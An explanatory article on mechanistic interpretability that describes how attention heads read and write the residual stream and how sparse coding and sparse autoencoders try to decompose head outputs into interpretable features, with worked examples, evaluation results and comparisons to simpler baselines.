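# Sparse coding of attention heads: decomposing head subspaces into interpretable features

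## What an attention head reads and writes

Sparse coding of attention heads is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a trained neural network's weights and internal activity to work out what the network computes. An attention head is a small component that occurs many times in every transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. It carries information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Most heads seem to carry several unrelated kinds of information, and sparse coding tries to split a head's output into pieces that a person can name individually.

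### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that encodes the token and, in many models, its position. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds another vector to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream, and there is one for every token position. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the sum into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

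A standard layer has two parts. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position separately. The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel, and it is the only part that moves information between positions.

GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards and a favourite test case in interpretability. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for 144 heads in total. Its residual stream has 768 dimensions and each head has 64, so the 12 heads in a layer together have as many dimensions as the stream.

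### One head, step by step

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head has four weight matrices, which training fixes. Three of them turn the 768 numbers of $x_i$ into shorter vectors of 64 numbers, the query, the key and the value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The head computes a score for each position $j$ up to and including the current position $i$, by taking the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$. Later positions are excluded because the model must not use the tokens it has to predict. A softmax then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to one.

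$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{64})}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{64}$ only keeps the scores in a convenient range. If three positions have scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The full set of weights is the head's attention pattern, and a head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a large weight.

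The pattern decides how the values mix:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

This vector of 64 numbers is the head output, and most methods for decomposing heads work on it. The notation $z$ comes from *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024); Elhage and colleagues call the same vector the result vector and write $r$. The head then multiplies the head output by the fourth matrix, the output matrix $W_O$, and adds the product $W_O z_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$.

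Programmers usually implement this last step by joining the 12 head outputs of a layer end to end into one vector of 768 numbers, $z_{\text{cat}}$, and multiplying it once by a large output matrix. The result is the same because the large matrix is the 12 small ones side by side, so the product is the sum of the 12 separate contributions. One can therefore treat the heads of a layer as independent units whose outputs add up.

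| Quantity | Size in GPT-2 Small | Role |
|---|---|---|
| $x_i$ | 768 | residual stream at position $i$ |
| $q_i, k_i, v_i$ | 64 each | query, key and value of one head |
| $W_Q, W_K, W_V$ | 64 × 768 | matrices that read from the stream |
| $z_i$ | 64 | head output: weighted sum of values |
| $W_O$ | 768 × 64 | matrix that writes to the stream |
| $z_{\text{cat}}$ | 768 | the 12 head outputs of one layer, joined |

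(These formulas leave out bias terms and layer normalisation, a rescaling that the model applies to $x_i$ before each layer reads it. Neither changes the argument.)

### Why a head has only 64 dimensions to write in

The output matrix has 64 columns, each a fixed direction in the 768-dimensional stream. Call them $c_1$ to $c_{64}$. Multiplying $W_O$ by $z$ means adding up these columns in the proportions that $z$ gives:

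$$W_O z = z_1 c_1 + z_2 c_2 + \dots + z_{64} c_{64}$$

For any text, the head's contribution is a weighted sum of the same 64 directions. It therefore lies in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions, a twelfth of the stream's total. The subspace is smaller if some of these directions are weighted sums of the others.

Reading has the same limit because the value matrix has only 64 rows. Any part of $x_j$ orthogonal to all of those rows is mapped to zero, so at least 704 of the 768 dimensions do not affect the head's values. The query and key matrices have their own reading subspaces, also of at most 64 dimensions each.

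Because each head writes to a small subspace, two heads can write to separate subspaces and need not interact. But not all heads can do this at once. In GPT-2 Small, the 144 heads have 9,216 output dimensions in total and share a residual stream of 768, so at most 12 heads could write to entirely separate subspaces if each used its full width. The limit within a head is tighter, because everything it carries from one position to another has to fit in 64 numbers. Elhage and colleagues class both the stream and the value vectors as "bottleneck activations", and they expected this to make the stream unusually hard to interpret.

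### The OV circuit and the QK circuit

Substituting the definitions into one another removes the intermediate vectors and leaves two matrix products. The head's contribution to the stream at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

and the score behind each weight $A_{ij}$, up to the constant, is

$$x_i^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$$

The product $W_O W_V$, called the OV circuit, determines what the head adds to the stream if it attends to a given position. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$, called the QK circuit, takes two residual vectors, one from the current position and one from a candidate source, and returns a single number. These numbers determine where the head attends. Both products are 768 × 768 matrices, but each has rank at most 64 because the head has only 64 dimensions.

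Recording the attention pattern on a text and holding it fixed makes a head a linear function of the residual stream. Much of the work on head outputs uses this method, since linear functions are far easier to decompose. The non-linear part of a head is all in the softmax, on the QK side.

The division also limits what one head can do. Suppose a head helps the model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit can make "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and the OV circuit can make "keep" raise the scores of "mind" and "bay". But the OV circuit's output doesn't depend on which word the head attended from, so the head must also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues point out this limit and often found such errors in small models.

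Each circuit can be studied separately. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found three heads that seemed to copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and tested this using only the OV circuit. They took the residual stream at a name's position early in the model, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix as if the head attended only to that position, and converted the result into token scores. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time for these three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

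Many newer models use grouped-query attention, which *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) defines as several heads sharing one set of keys and values. The heads in a group therefore read the same 64 or so dimensions of content, but each has its own queries, attention pattern and output matrix.

### An example: induction

The best-known head behaviour is induction. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and "Harry" appears again later, an induction head raises the score of "Potter" as the next token. In general, it favours B after the sequence A, B, …, A.

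*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes the mechanism as a circuit of two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward, so the residual stream at the first "Potter" also records that the preceding token was "Harry". The head in the later layer is the induction head. At the second "Harry", its query matches keys that encode "preceded by Harry", so it attends to "Potter", and its OV circuit copies "Potter" into the prediction. A single-layer model can't do this because the induction head needs the earlier head's output to compute its attention.

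The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Wang and colleagues used this to find induction heads in GPT-2 Small. They fed the model a sequence of 100 random tokens, repeated once, and measured how strongly each head attended from a repeated token to the token that had followed its first occurrence. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 (numbered by layer and head, counting from zero) were among the five highest. The two heads that attended most strongly to the previous token, 2.2 and 4.11, are in earlier layers, as the mechanism requires. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) stresses that ordinary heads learn this behaviour in ordinary training, without being designed for it.

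"Induction head" is a satisfying label, and it would be convenient if each of the 144 heads had one like it.

### Features and superposition

Interpretability researchers describe the contents of vectors such as $x$ and $z$ in terms of features. A feature is a direction in the vector's space that represents one property of the input, for instance that the text is in French or that the preceding token was "Harry". The definition is not fully settled. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions without firmly adopting any of them.

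Behind the term stands the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a model's internal vector is, at least approximately, a sum of feature directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$, each multiplied by the strength $f_1, f_2, \dots$ with which its property is present:

$$x = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + \dots$$

The feature strengths may depend on the text in complicated ways, and only the step from strengths to vector has to be linear. The classic evidence for this linearity comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". There are also theoretical reasons to expect it, since most of a network's arithmetic consists of linear maps. Sparse coding depends on this hypothesis, which is still unproven.

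A 64-dimensional space has room for only 64 directions at right angles. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it by training a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three when all five were always active, but it stored more than two when each was active only rarely.

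Rarity matters because features that share dimensions interfere with one another. Five directions spaced evenly round a circle are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 produces a false reading of about 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, on each of its two neighbours. If neighbouring features are rarely active together, the network can subtract a constant and set anything below zero to zero with very little loss. Setting negative values to zero is a non-linear step, and the purely linear version of the toy network never stored more features than it had dimensions. The experiment shows that superposition can happen, but not how much of it occurs in a real language model.

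### Neither the coordinate nor the head

The obvious way to take $z$ apart would be to look at its 64 coordinates one at a time. The architecture gives no reason to expect anything there. Take any invertible 64 × 64 matrix $R$, a rotation for example, and replace $W_V$ by $R W_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_O R^{-1}$. Every coordinate of $z$ changes, but the head adds exactly what it added before, because

$$W_O R^{-1} R\, z = W_O z$$

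The model behaves identically under infinitely many choices of coordinates, so no choice is inherently more meaningful than the others. MLP neurons are different because the network applies a non-linear function to each one separately, which gives features some reason to align with individual neurons.

The other obvious unit is the whole head, but a head can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to, or does, several unrelated things. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites a head in a four-layer transformer that attends roughly to the previous token in some parts of a prompt and performs induction in others. Polysemanticity doesn't require superposition, because 64 dimensions have room for dozens of unrelated features at right angles. Kissane and colleagues estimate that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small are polysemantic. Their estimate isn't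 independent of the method, since it rests on human judgement of features found with sparse autoencoders, the networks most often used for sparse coding. But even if it is off by a fair amount, most of the heads would still be polysemantic.

This undermines the most common experiment on heads, switching one off to see what the model gets wrong. If the head does four jobs, all four fail together, and the experimenter learns that the head matters but not what it does. A head can also be too small a unit. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* argues that one function may extend over several heads. If the interpretable features in a head are directions in its 64-dimensional space, neither the architecture nor the list of heads shows which directions they are, or how many.

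## How sparse coding finds features

Sparse coding assumes the linear representation hypothesis and infers the features from the vectors. Given a large number of recorded vectors, it looks for a set of directions that can rebuild all of them, using only a few directions for each vector.

### The objective

Let $a$ be an activation, the usual name for any internal vector of a model, such as the residual stream $x$ or the head output $z$. Sparse coding looks for $n$ directions $d_1$ to $d_n$, which together form the dictionary, and for a separate code on every token, a list of $n$ strengths $f_1$ to $f_n$. With the directions as the columns of a matrix $D$, the standard objective is

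$$\min_{D,\,f}\ \sum_{\text{tokens}} \Big( \tfrac12 \lVert a - D f\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1 \Big), \qquad \lVert d_i\rVert_2 \le 1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and the sum that approximates it. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the strengths (their L1 norm), and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to accuracy. The length of each direction is limited because longer directions with smaller strengths would otherwise give the same sum at a lower penalty.

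Penalizing the number of active features would encourage sparsity more directly than the L1 penalty, which adds up their strengths. But finding the best code under a cap on that number is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. With the L1 penalty and a fixed dictionary, the problem is convex, so an algorithm that keeps going downhill reaches the best solution.

Dictionaries are usually overcomplete, meaning that they have more directions than the activation has dimensions. Infinitely many codes can then rebuild the same activation exactly, so sparse coding uses sparsity to choose among them. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives conditions under which the choice is correct. If $k$ of $n$ features are active and the directions are suitably random, recovery takes on the order of $k \ln(n/k)$ dimensions. *Stop Probing,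 Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million features with 100 active at once. Sparse coding needs about 920 dimensions for this, while reading all the features with a single linear map would need about 20,000.

Those figures leave out constant factors. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, recovery became nearly perfect at about twice $k \ln(n/k)$ dimensions. By that rule, the 64 dimensions of a GPT-2 Small head would be enough to recover five active features out of about 3,000, or ten out of about 245. Real feature directions are not random, so this is a rough guide at best, but it shows how quickly the number of features a head can represent falls as more of them are active together.

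### Three features in a plane

A small example makes the interference visible. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, place three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Any two of the three feature directions have a dot product of $-\tfrac12$, and the three add up to zero. Suppose feature strengths are never negative. The simplest way to read the features is to take the dot product of $a$ with each direction and set negative results to zero, an operation called ReLU. The table compares this method with non-negative L1 coding, where $\lambda$ is close to zero.

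| Active at strength 1 | Activation $a$ | Dot products | ReLU reading | L1 coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| feature 1 | $d_1$ | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| features 1 and 2 | $d_1 + d_2$ | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| all three | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is active, it is recovered exactly, because its interference on the other two is negative and ReLU removes that interference. If two are active, each lowers the other's reading by half.

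L1 coding gets this case right because it compares whole codes. Every code that rebuilds $d_1 + d_2$ has the form $(1+t,\ 1+t,\ t)$, since adding the same amount to all three strengths doesn't change the reconstruction. Strengths can't be negative, so $t$ is at least zero, and the sum $2 + 3t$ is smallest at $t = 0$. If negative strengths were allowed, the code with the smallest L1 norm would be $(0, 0, -1)$, which uses only the third feature, the one that is absent.

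A larger $\lambda$ makes sparse coding underestimate feature strengths even when the right features are on, a systematic error known as shrinkage. In the two-feature case the best strengths are $1 - 2\lambda$, so a penalty of 0.05 turns (1, 1, 0) into (0.9, 0.9, 0). No method can recover the case of three active features, because the activation is the same as when nothing is active. Sparse coding relies on such combinations being rare.

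### Computing a code by iteration

The best-known algorithm for the L1 problem is ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. It starts with all strengths at zero and repeats one update:

$$f \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\big(f + \eta\, D^\top (a - D f) - \eta \lambda\big)$$

The difference $a - Df$ is the part of the activation that the current code does not reconstruct. The update raises the strengths of directions that point along this remainder, lowers all strengths slightly because of the penalty, and sets any negative strengths to zero. The step size $\eta$ has to be small enough for the process to converge. FISTA, a faster version, extrapolates from the last two estimates before each update. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, it takes 100 to 300 iterations per activation.

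In the example with features 1 and 2 active, ISTA with a step size of 2/3 and a negligible penalty gives both features a strength of 1/3 after one update, 5/9 after two, 19/27 after three and 0.98 after ten. The ReLU reading of 0.5 is equivalent to one ISTA update with a somewhat larger step size.

Matching pursuit is an older and greedier method. It picks the direction with the largest dot product, uses that dot product as the strength, subtracts the result from the activation and repeats with the remainder. It does not go back to correct earlier strengths. For the activation $d_1 + d_2$, the directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ tie. If the algorithm takes $d_1$ first, it gives feature 1 a strength of 0.5 and then feature 2 a strength of 0.75. It picks the right features, but the strengths are wrong and depend on the order.

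All of this assumes a known dictionary. Classical dictionary learning finds one by repeatedly computing the codes with the dictionary fixed, then improving the dictionary with the codes fixed.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, replaces the iteration with a single pass through a small neural network:

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

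The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature, and $\sigma$ is ReLU in the basic version. The columns of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary, and $\hat a$ is the reconstruction. The two $b$ vectors are offsets. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets together by gradient descent, using a loss that combines the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. After training, computing a code takes one matrix multiplication.

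The ReLU reading in the 120-degree example is such an encoder, with its rows equal to the dictionary vectors and all offsets at zero. Changing the rows would not make it accurate. With $a = (a_1, a_2)$, the true strength of feature 1 is $a_1 + a_2/\sqrt3$ when features 1 and 2 are active, and $a_1 - a_2/\sqrt3$ when features 1 and 3 are active. An encoder unit computes only one linear formula when its output is above zero, so it can't give the correct strength in both cases.

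An encoder with an extra layer could represent both formulas, but it still has to learn them from examples. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this with three features in a plane, leaving the combination of features 1 and 3 out of the training data. The larger encoder recovered the combinations it had been trained on almost perfectly. It failed completely on the missing one, representing every activation with combinations from its training data instead. Iterative inference doesn't depend on past examples in this way, because it needs only the activation and the dictionary.

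### How the encoder became standard

Sparse coding was used on images before it was used on language models. In 1996 Olshausen and Field learned a sparse code for patches of natural images, and the dictionary entries came to resemble the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex, which respond to edges at a particular place and angle. Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to transformers in 2021 and found many interpretable features in the residual stream. In 2022 Sharkey, Braun and Millidge used SAEs for the same purpose.

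For a while it was unclear which method to prefer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) leaned towards SAEs because full dictionary learning might solve a subtly different problem from the one of interest, but the team also found SAEs more fragile and more sensitive to training settings. Shi and colleagues trace one argument for the encoder to Bricken and colleagues and to Rajamanoharan and colleagues. It holds that the model's later layers read features with linear maps and simple non-linear steps, so the model may be unable to use a feature that only an iterative solver can detect. This is plausible, but neither group tested it.

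Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. published their SAE results on language models later in 2023. Most work since has followed them, including Kissane et al.'s work on attention outputs. Dictionaries grew quickly, and by 2024 researchers had trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4 and one with 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet.

### What L1, TopK and JumpReLU change

The basic SAE uses ReLU and an L1 penalty. The penalty pushes down the strength of every active feature, including those that should be on, which is called shrinkage. Later variants mostly try to separate deciding whether a feature is on from estimating its strength.

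TopK keeps a fixed number $k$ of the largest encoder values on each token and sets the rest to zero. This lets the researcher set the sparsity directly, without a penalty, but a simple token gets as many active features as a complicated one. BatchTopK limits the average number of active features per token over a batch, so the number can vary between tokens.

JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta$. It passes a value through unchanged if the value reaches the threshold and returns zero otherwise. Training penalises the number of active features instead of their total strength. Because this number changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient, and training has to use an approximate one.

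Suppose the encoder produces the values 3.0, 0.4, 0.2 and −1.0 for four features. ReLU keeps the first three. TopK with $k = 1$ keeps only 3.0. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 keeps 3.0 and 0.4. None of these rules corrects for overlap between directions, so in the 120-degree example, TopK with $k = 2$ still returns 0.5 for both features.

Gated SAEs, another variant aimed at shrinkage, often need only about half as many active features for the same accuracy. According to Shi and colleagues, little of that gain comes from removing shrinkage itself, and most of it is associated with better learned directions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) compared six versions on a medium-sized model, with about 260,000 features in the standard dictionary. The newer variants beat the basic L1 version on tests of how well a language model could predict when a feature is active, but their scores were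 so close to one another that the team advised against drawing conclusions from the differences.

### L0, loss recovered and dead features

Three quantities recur in almost every SAE experiment.

L0 is the average number of features active on a token. A low L0 gives short explanations but usually a worse reconstruction, so a reconstruction score is hard to interpret without the L0. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that L0 also affects which features the dictionary contains. A single entry tends to mix several correlated features when L0 is too low, and other kinds of mixture appear when it is too high.

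Loss recovered measures how much of the model's ability to predict text survives the reconstruction. The experimenter runs the model three times: normally, with the reconstruction in place of the activation, and with zeros in its place. Write $L$ for the average prediction loss in each case, where lower is better. Then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

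If the normal loss is 3.00, replacing the activation with zeros might raise it to 3.40, and replacing it with the reconstruction might raise it to 3.02. The score is then 0.38/0.40, or 95%. If zeros raise the loss only to 3.04, the same 0.02 increase from the reconstruction gives a score of 50%. Percentages from different parts of a model are therefore hard to compare. Some researchers replace the activation with its average instead of zeros, which also changes the denominator.

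Dead features are dictionary entries that never or almost never activate. A feature that doesn't activate receives almost no training signal, so it tends to stay dead, which makes the dictionary effectively smaller than its nominal size. Of the 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 12 million were alive. Shi and colleagues report that up to 90% of the entries in large dictionaries can die without preventive measures. Gao and colleagues kept the share to 7% in their GPT-4 dictionary, partly with an extra loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss.

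These numbers don't measure whether the directions are the right ones. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), whose results Shi and colleagues discuss, generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained about two thirds of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions. Plain TopK found 99.9% of them in the same setting. Not every SAE fails this way, but explained variance alone would not have revealed the failure.

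### Is the encoder or the dictionary to blame?

In the 120-degree example, the true dictionary is given, so the error comes from the encoder. An SAE also has to learn its dictionary, and errors in the dictionary are easy to confuse with errors from the encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues designed their study to separate the two.

The study used synthetic activations generated from between 50 and 10,000 known features with random directions. In most experiments, ten features were active at a time. Some combinations of features were left out of the training data and appeared only in a separate test. The main score pairs each learned feature with a true one and averages the correlation between their strengths, so 1 means perfect recovery. The study compared ordinary SAEs, classical dictionary learning and a hybrid that kept a trained SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with FISTA to compute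 the codes.

| Dictionary | Code | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| true directions | FISTA | 0.95 or more at every size |
| classical dictionary learning | FISTA | about 0.75–0.95, falling to 0.3 with 10,000 features |
| from an SAE | SAE encoder | about 0.15–0.4 |
| from an SAE | FISTA | about 0.15–0.4 |

The top row shows that the task is solvable. In the bottom two rows, replacing the encoder with proper inference barely raised the score, so the encoder was not the main problem. Tuning the penalty helped a little, raising the score of some SAEs from about 0.25 to 0.4 with 5,000 features. The directions themselves were wrong, which no method of computing a code can correct.

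More data didn't help the SAEs either. With 100 features, classical dictionary learning rose from about 0.5 with 100 training samples to 0.98 with 1,000, while ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 and JumpReLU got worse. With 5,000 features, ReLU SAEs switched on about 120 features when ten were active, and fewer than 1% of these were correct.

TopK is a partial exception here too. With 100 features, its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones. It is unclear whether this advantage holds in larger dictionaries, because it disappears according to the paper's text but persists at every size according to one of the captions.

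The classical method did well in the study up to about 500 or 1,000 features, but it also failed to find the directions once there were several thousand, so the study gives little reason to return to it. A single head with 64 dimensions may well hold few enough features for the method to work, which would make it an easier case than the residual stream. But the study used synthetic features with random directions and no hierarchy, and real features probably differ in both respects.

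The true dictionary is unknown for real activations, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared how well a simple classifier could sort texts using each method's codes. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the average accuracy over eight datasets was 95.8% with classical dictionary learning, 94.6% with a TopK SAE, and 95.6% with the raw activations. The two methods rank in the same order as in the synthetic results, but the differences are small, and the test included no unseen combinations of features.

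### When the objective favours the wrong features

Even with better optimisation, the sparsity penalty can favour a misleading dictionary. The clearest case is absorption, which Chanin and colleagues derived for features where one implies the other. For example, any token that is the word *short* also starts with S. If the dictionary has a separate direction for each of these two features, the code for *short* has both active at strength 1, for a penalty of 2. If the *short* direction also includes the "starts with S" part, that feature alone can reconstruct the whole activation. With the direction scaled to unit length, its strength is $\sqrt2$, about 1.41, so the penalty falls while the reconstruction stays perfect.

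The "starts with S" feature now has an exception that nobody would notice from its strongest examples. Shi and colleagues describe this in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. A feature that detected words beginning with S quite well did not activate on "short", where a feature for that word activated instead. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, reduced the rate of absorption in spelling tests from 0.49 to 0.05.

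### Simple baselines that beat SAEs

Even a flawed dictionary could be useful in practice. Two comparisons from 2025 tested this against much simpler methods, and the SAEs lost both.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tests whether a method can detect a given concept in a text and whether it can steer a model's writing towards that concept. It uses 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models, with 144 training examples per concept, half of which express it. A language model grades the steered texts from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a text that fails on one criterion scores badly.

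For steering, prompting the model worked best, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, one of the best methods was difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it. Wu and colleagues concluded that SAEs were not competitive on either task.

Kantamneni and colleagues studied probing, training a small classifier to read a property from a model's activations. They chose conditions in which sparse features might be expected to help, such as scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and a change in the kind of text. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, classifiers on SAE features did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression in every condition, although they did better on some datasets. Adding these classifiers to a collection of other methods brought no consistent improvement.

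The frozen-dictionary experiments of Korznikov and colleagues are harder to dismiss because they concern the SAE's own learned directions. They fixed parts of the SAE at their random starting values, or kept the directions close to those values, and trained the rest. These constrained SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When a classifier could use only a single feature, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. If nearly random directions do almost as well, a high score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found anything in the model.

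### The case for continuing

Some replies dispute the results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* used badly chosen features. Its SAE features had labels written by a language model, and all shared one steering strength. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. They checked how often each feature was active in posts with a given tag, kept the 50 best matches that also seemed able to affect the output, and tuned the steering strength for each one.

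With this procedure, SAEs came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute, but still did worse than prompting. Poor labels therefore explain part of the earlier failure. However, the procedure loses some of the appeal of SAEs because it needs labelled data and keeps only the best matches, which is an easier task than steering towards any concept a user might name.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead argue that the failures are evidence against current methods of learning a dictionary, but not against superposition or sparse coding. That is reasonable, but someone who wants to analyse a model today still has to use one of the existing dictionaries.

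The better defence is that the comparisons don't measure the main purpose of an SAE. Unlike a probe or a difference in means, an SAE doesn't need a concept chosen in advance or examples of it, so it can propose features that nobody was looking for. This matters a great deal for attention heads, because there is no list of what the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small carry. But proposing hypotheses is only useful if enough of them turn out to be true. In 2023, Anthropic worried that dictionary learning might be "a convenient lens which might reveal some features while obscuring others".

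Interventions on a well-understood task offer a stricter check than the usual scores. Makelov and colleagues used the sentence about Mary and John, because earlier work had established which of its properties matter in GPT-2 Small. They tested whether changing a few features had the same effect as changing the names in the prompt. SAEs trained on the task did nearly as well as a dictionary built by hand from the known properties, while SAEs trained on general text did worse. SAEs with decoders frozen at their random starting values did much worse than those with trained decoders, so the learned directions mattered, at least on this test.

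## A dictionary for a single head

The most direct way to apply sparse coding to attention is to take one head and treat its output like any other activation. A researcher runs the model on a lot of text, records the 64 numbers of $z$ at every token, and fits a dictionary of, say, 1,024 directions to them. The researcher then labels each feature by listing the tokens on which it is strongest, reading the surrounding text, and looking for what the passages have in common.

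A feature can also be checked by its effect on the model's output. Only the output matrix is applied to $z$ before it is added to the residual stream, so a feature with direction $d_i$ always pushes the stream in the direction $W_O d_i$. Multiplying this by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens the feature makes more likely if later layers don't interfere. A feature that is strongest just before dates and also makes the names of months more likely is easier to trust than one supported only by a suggestive list of passages.

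One can also fit the dictionary to $W_O z$, the head's contribution to the stream. This vector has 768 entries but lies in the head's 64-dimensional subspace, so it normally holds the same information as $z$. The resulting dictionaries can still differ because the two versions measure reconstruction error differently.

### Finding the heads behind a task

O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, coded each head's contribution to the stream separately, although all heads shared one SAE. They wanted to find circuits, the sets of components that carry out a particular task, and chose three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already worked out by hand:

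- Indirect object identification, the task in the sentence about Mary and John. The counterexamples replace the second "John" with a third name, so there is no obvious answer.
- Greater-than. The model should complete "The AI war lasted from 2024 to 20" with two digits above 24. In the counterexamples the sentence ends in "19", and no completion makes sense.
- Docstring. The model should predict the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. The counterexamples use random argument names.

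For each text, O'Neill and Bui averaged every head's output over the token positions. They trained an SAE with 200 features on ten texts, half of them counterexamples, and then reduced each code to the number of its strongest feature, so every head has one integer per text. A head scores highly if many of its integers occur on genuine examples but never on counterexamples. For example, if a head's strongest feature is sometimes 17 and sometimes 60 on genuine examples, but always 17 on counterexamples, only 60 is unique to the genuine examples. That is one of the head's two integers, so its normalised score is one half.

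The table compares the resulting rankings with those of three older methods, which estimate how much replacing a component's activation with one from a corrupted prompt changes the model's output. The measure is ROC AUC, the probability that a random head in the known circuit ranks above a random head outside it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Task | SAE codes | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
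|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.915 | 0.938 | 0.941 | 0.889 |
| Greater-than | 0.832 | 0.766 | 0.811 | 0.631 |
| Indirect object | 0.853 | 0.777 | 0.797 | 0.728 |

With the same settings for every task, the SAE codes did best on the two GPT-2 Small tasks and third best on the docstring task, which uses a smaller model. They also identified heads 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the score of the correct name and which ACDC had trouble finding. The procedure usually took less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 Small, whereas ACDC can take hours.

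O'Neill and Bui also tested the 40 heads they had selected for the indirect object task by keeping those heads' normal activations and giving all other heads activations from corrupted prompts. The correct name's logit was then 3.62 higher than the wrong name's, compared with 3.55 in the intact model and 4.11 for the 26 heads of the hand-made circuit. With 40 random heads from outside the selection, the wrong name's logit was higher by about 2.

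These are good results for finding heads, but sparse coding may contribute little to them. O'Neill and Bui also scored heads without an SAE, using the distance between a head's average output on examples and its average output on counterexamples. This measure did worse than the SAE codes with ten texts, but with about 500 it reached 0.80 to 0.85 on both GPT-2 tasks, nearly the same as the SAE. On the docstring task, it got worse with more texts. The SAE method needed all 500 texts to score heads well on the greater-than task.

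More training data also made the SAE worse on the GPT-2 tasks, where it did best with five to ten texts. If the dictionary were approaching the features that the heads carry, more data should improve the results. In a separate SAE for greater-than, the codes separated the texts almost perfectly by century but only roughly by year, even though the year determines the answer. Because the method keeps only the strongest feature of a code, it also can't show two things that a head carries on the same text. The method is useful for deciding which heads to study, but finding out what they do takes further work.

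### Coding a head against the vocabulary

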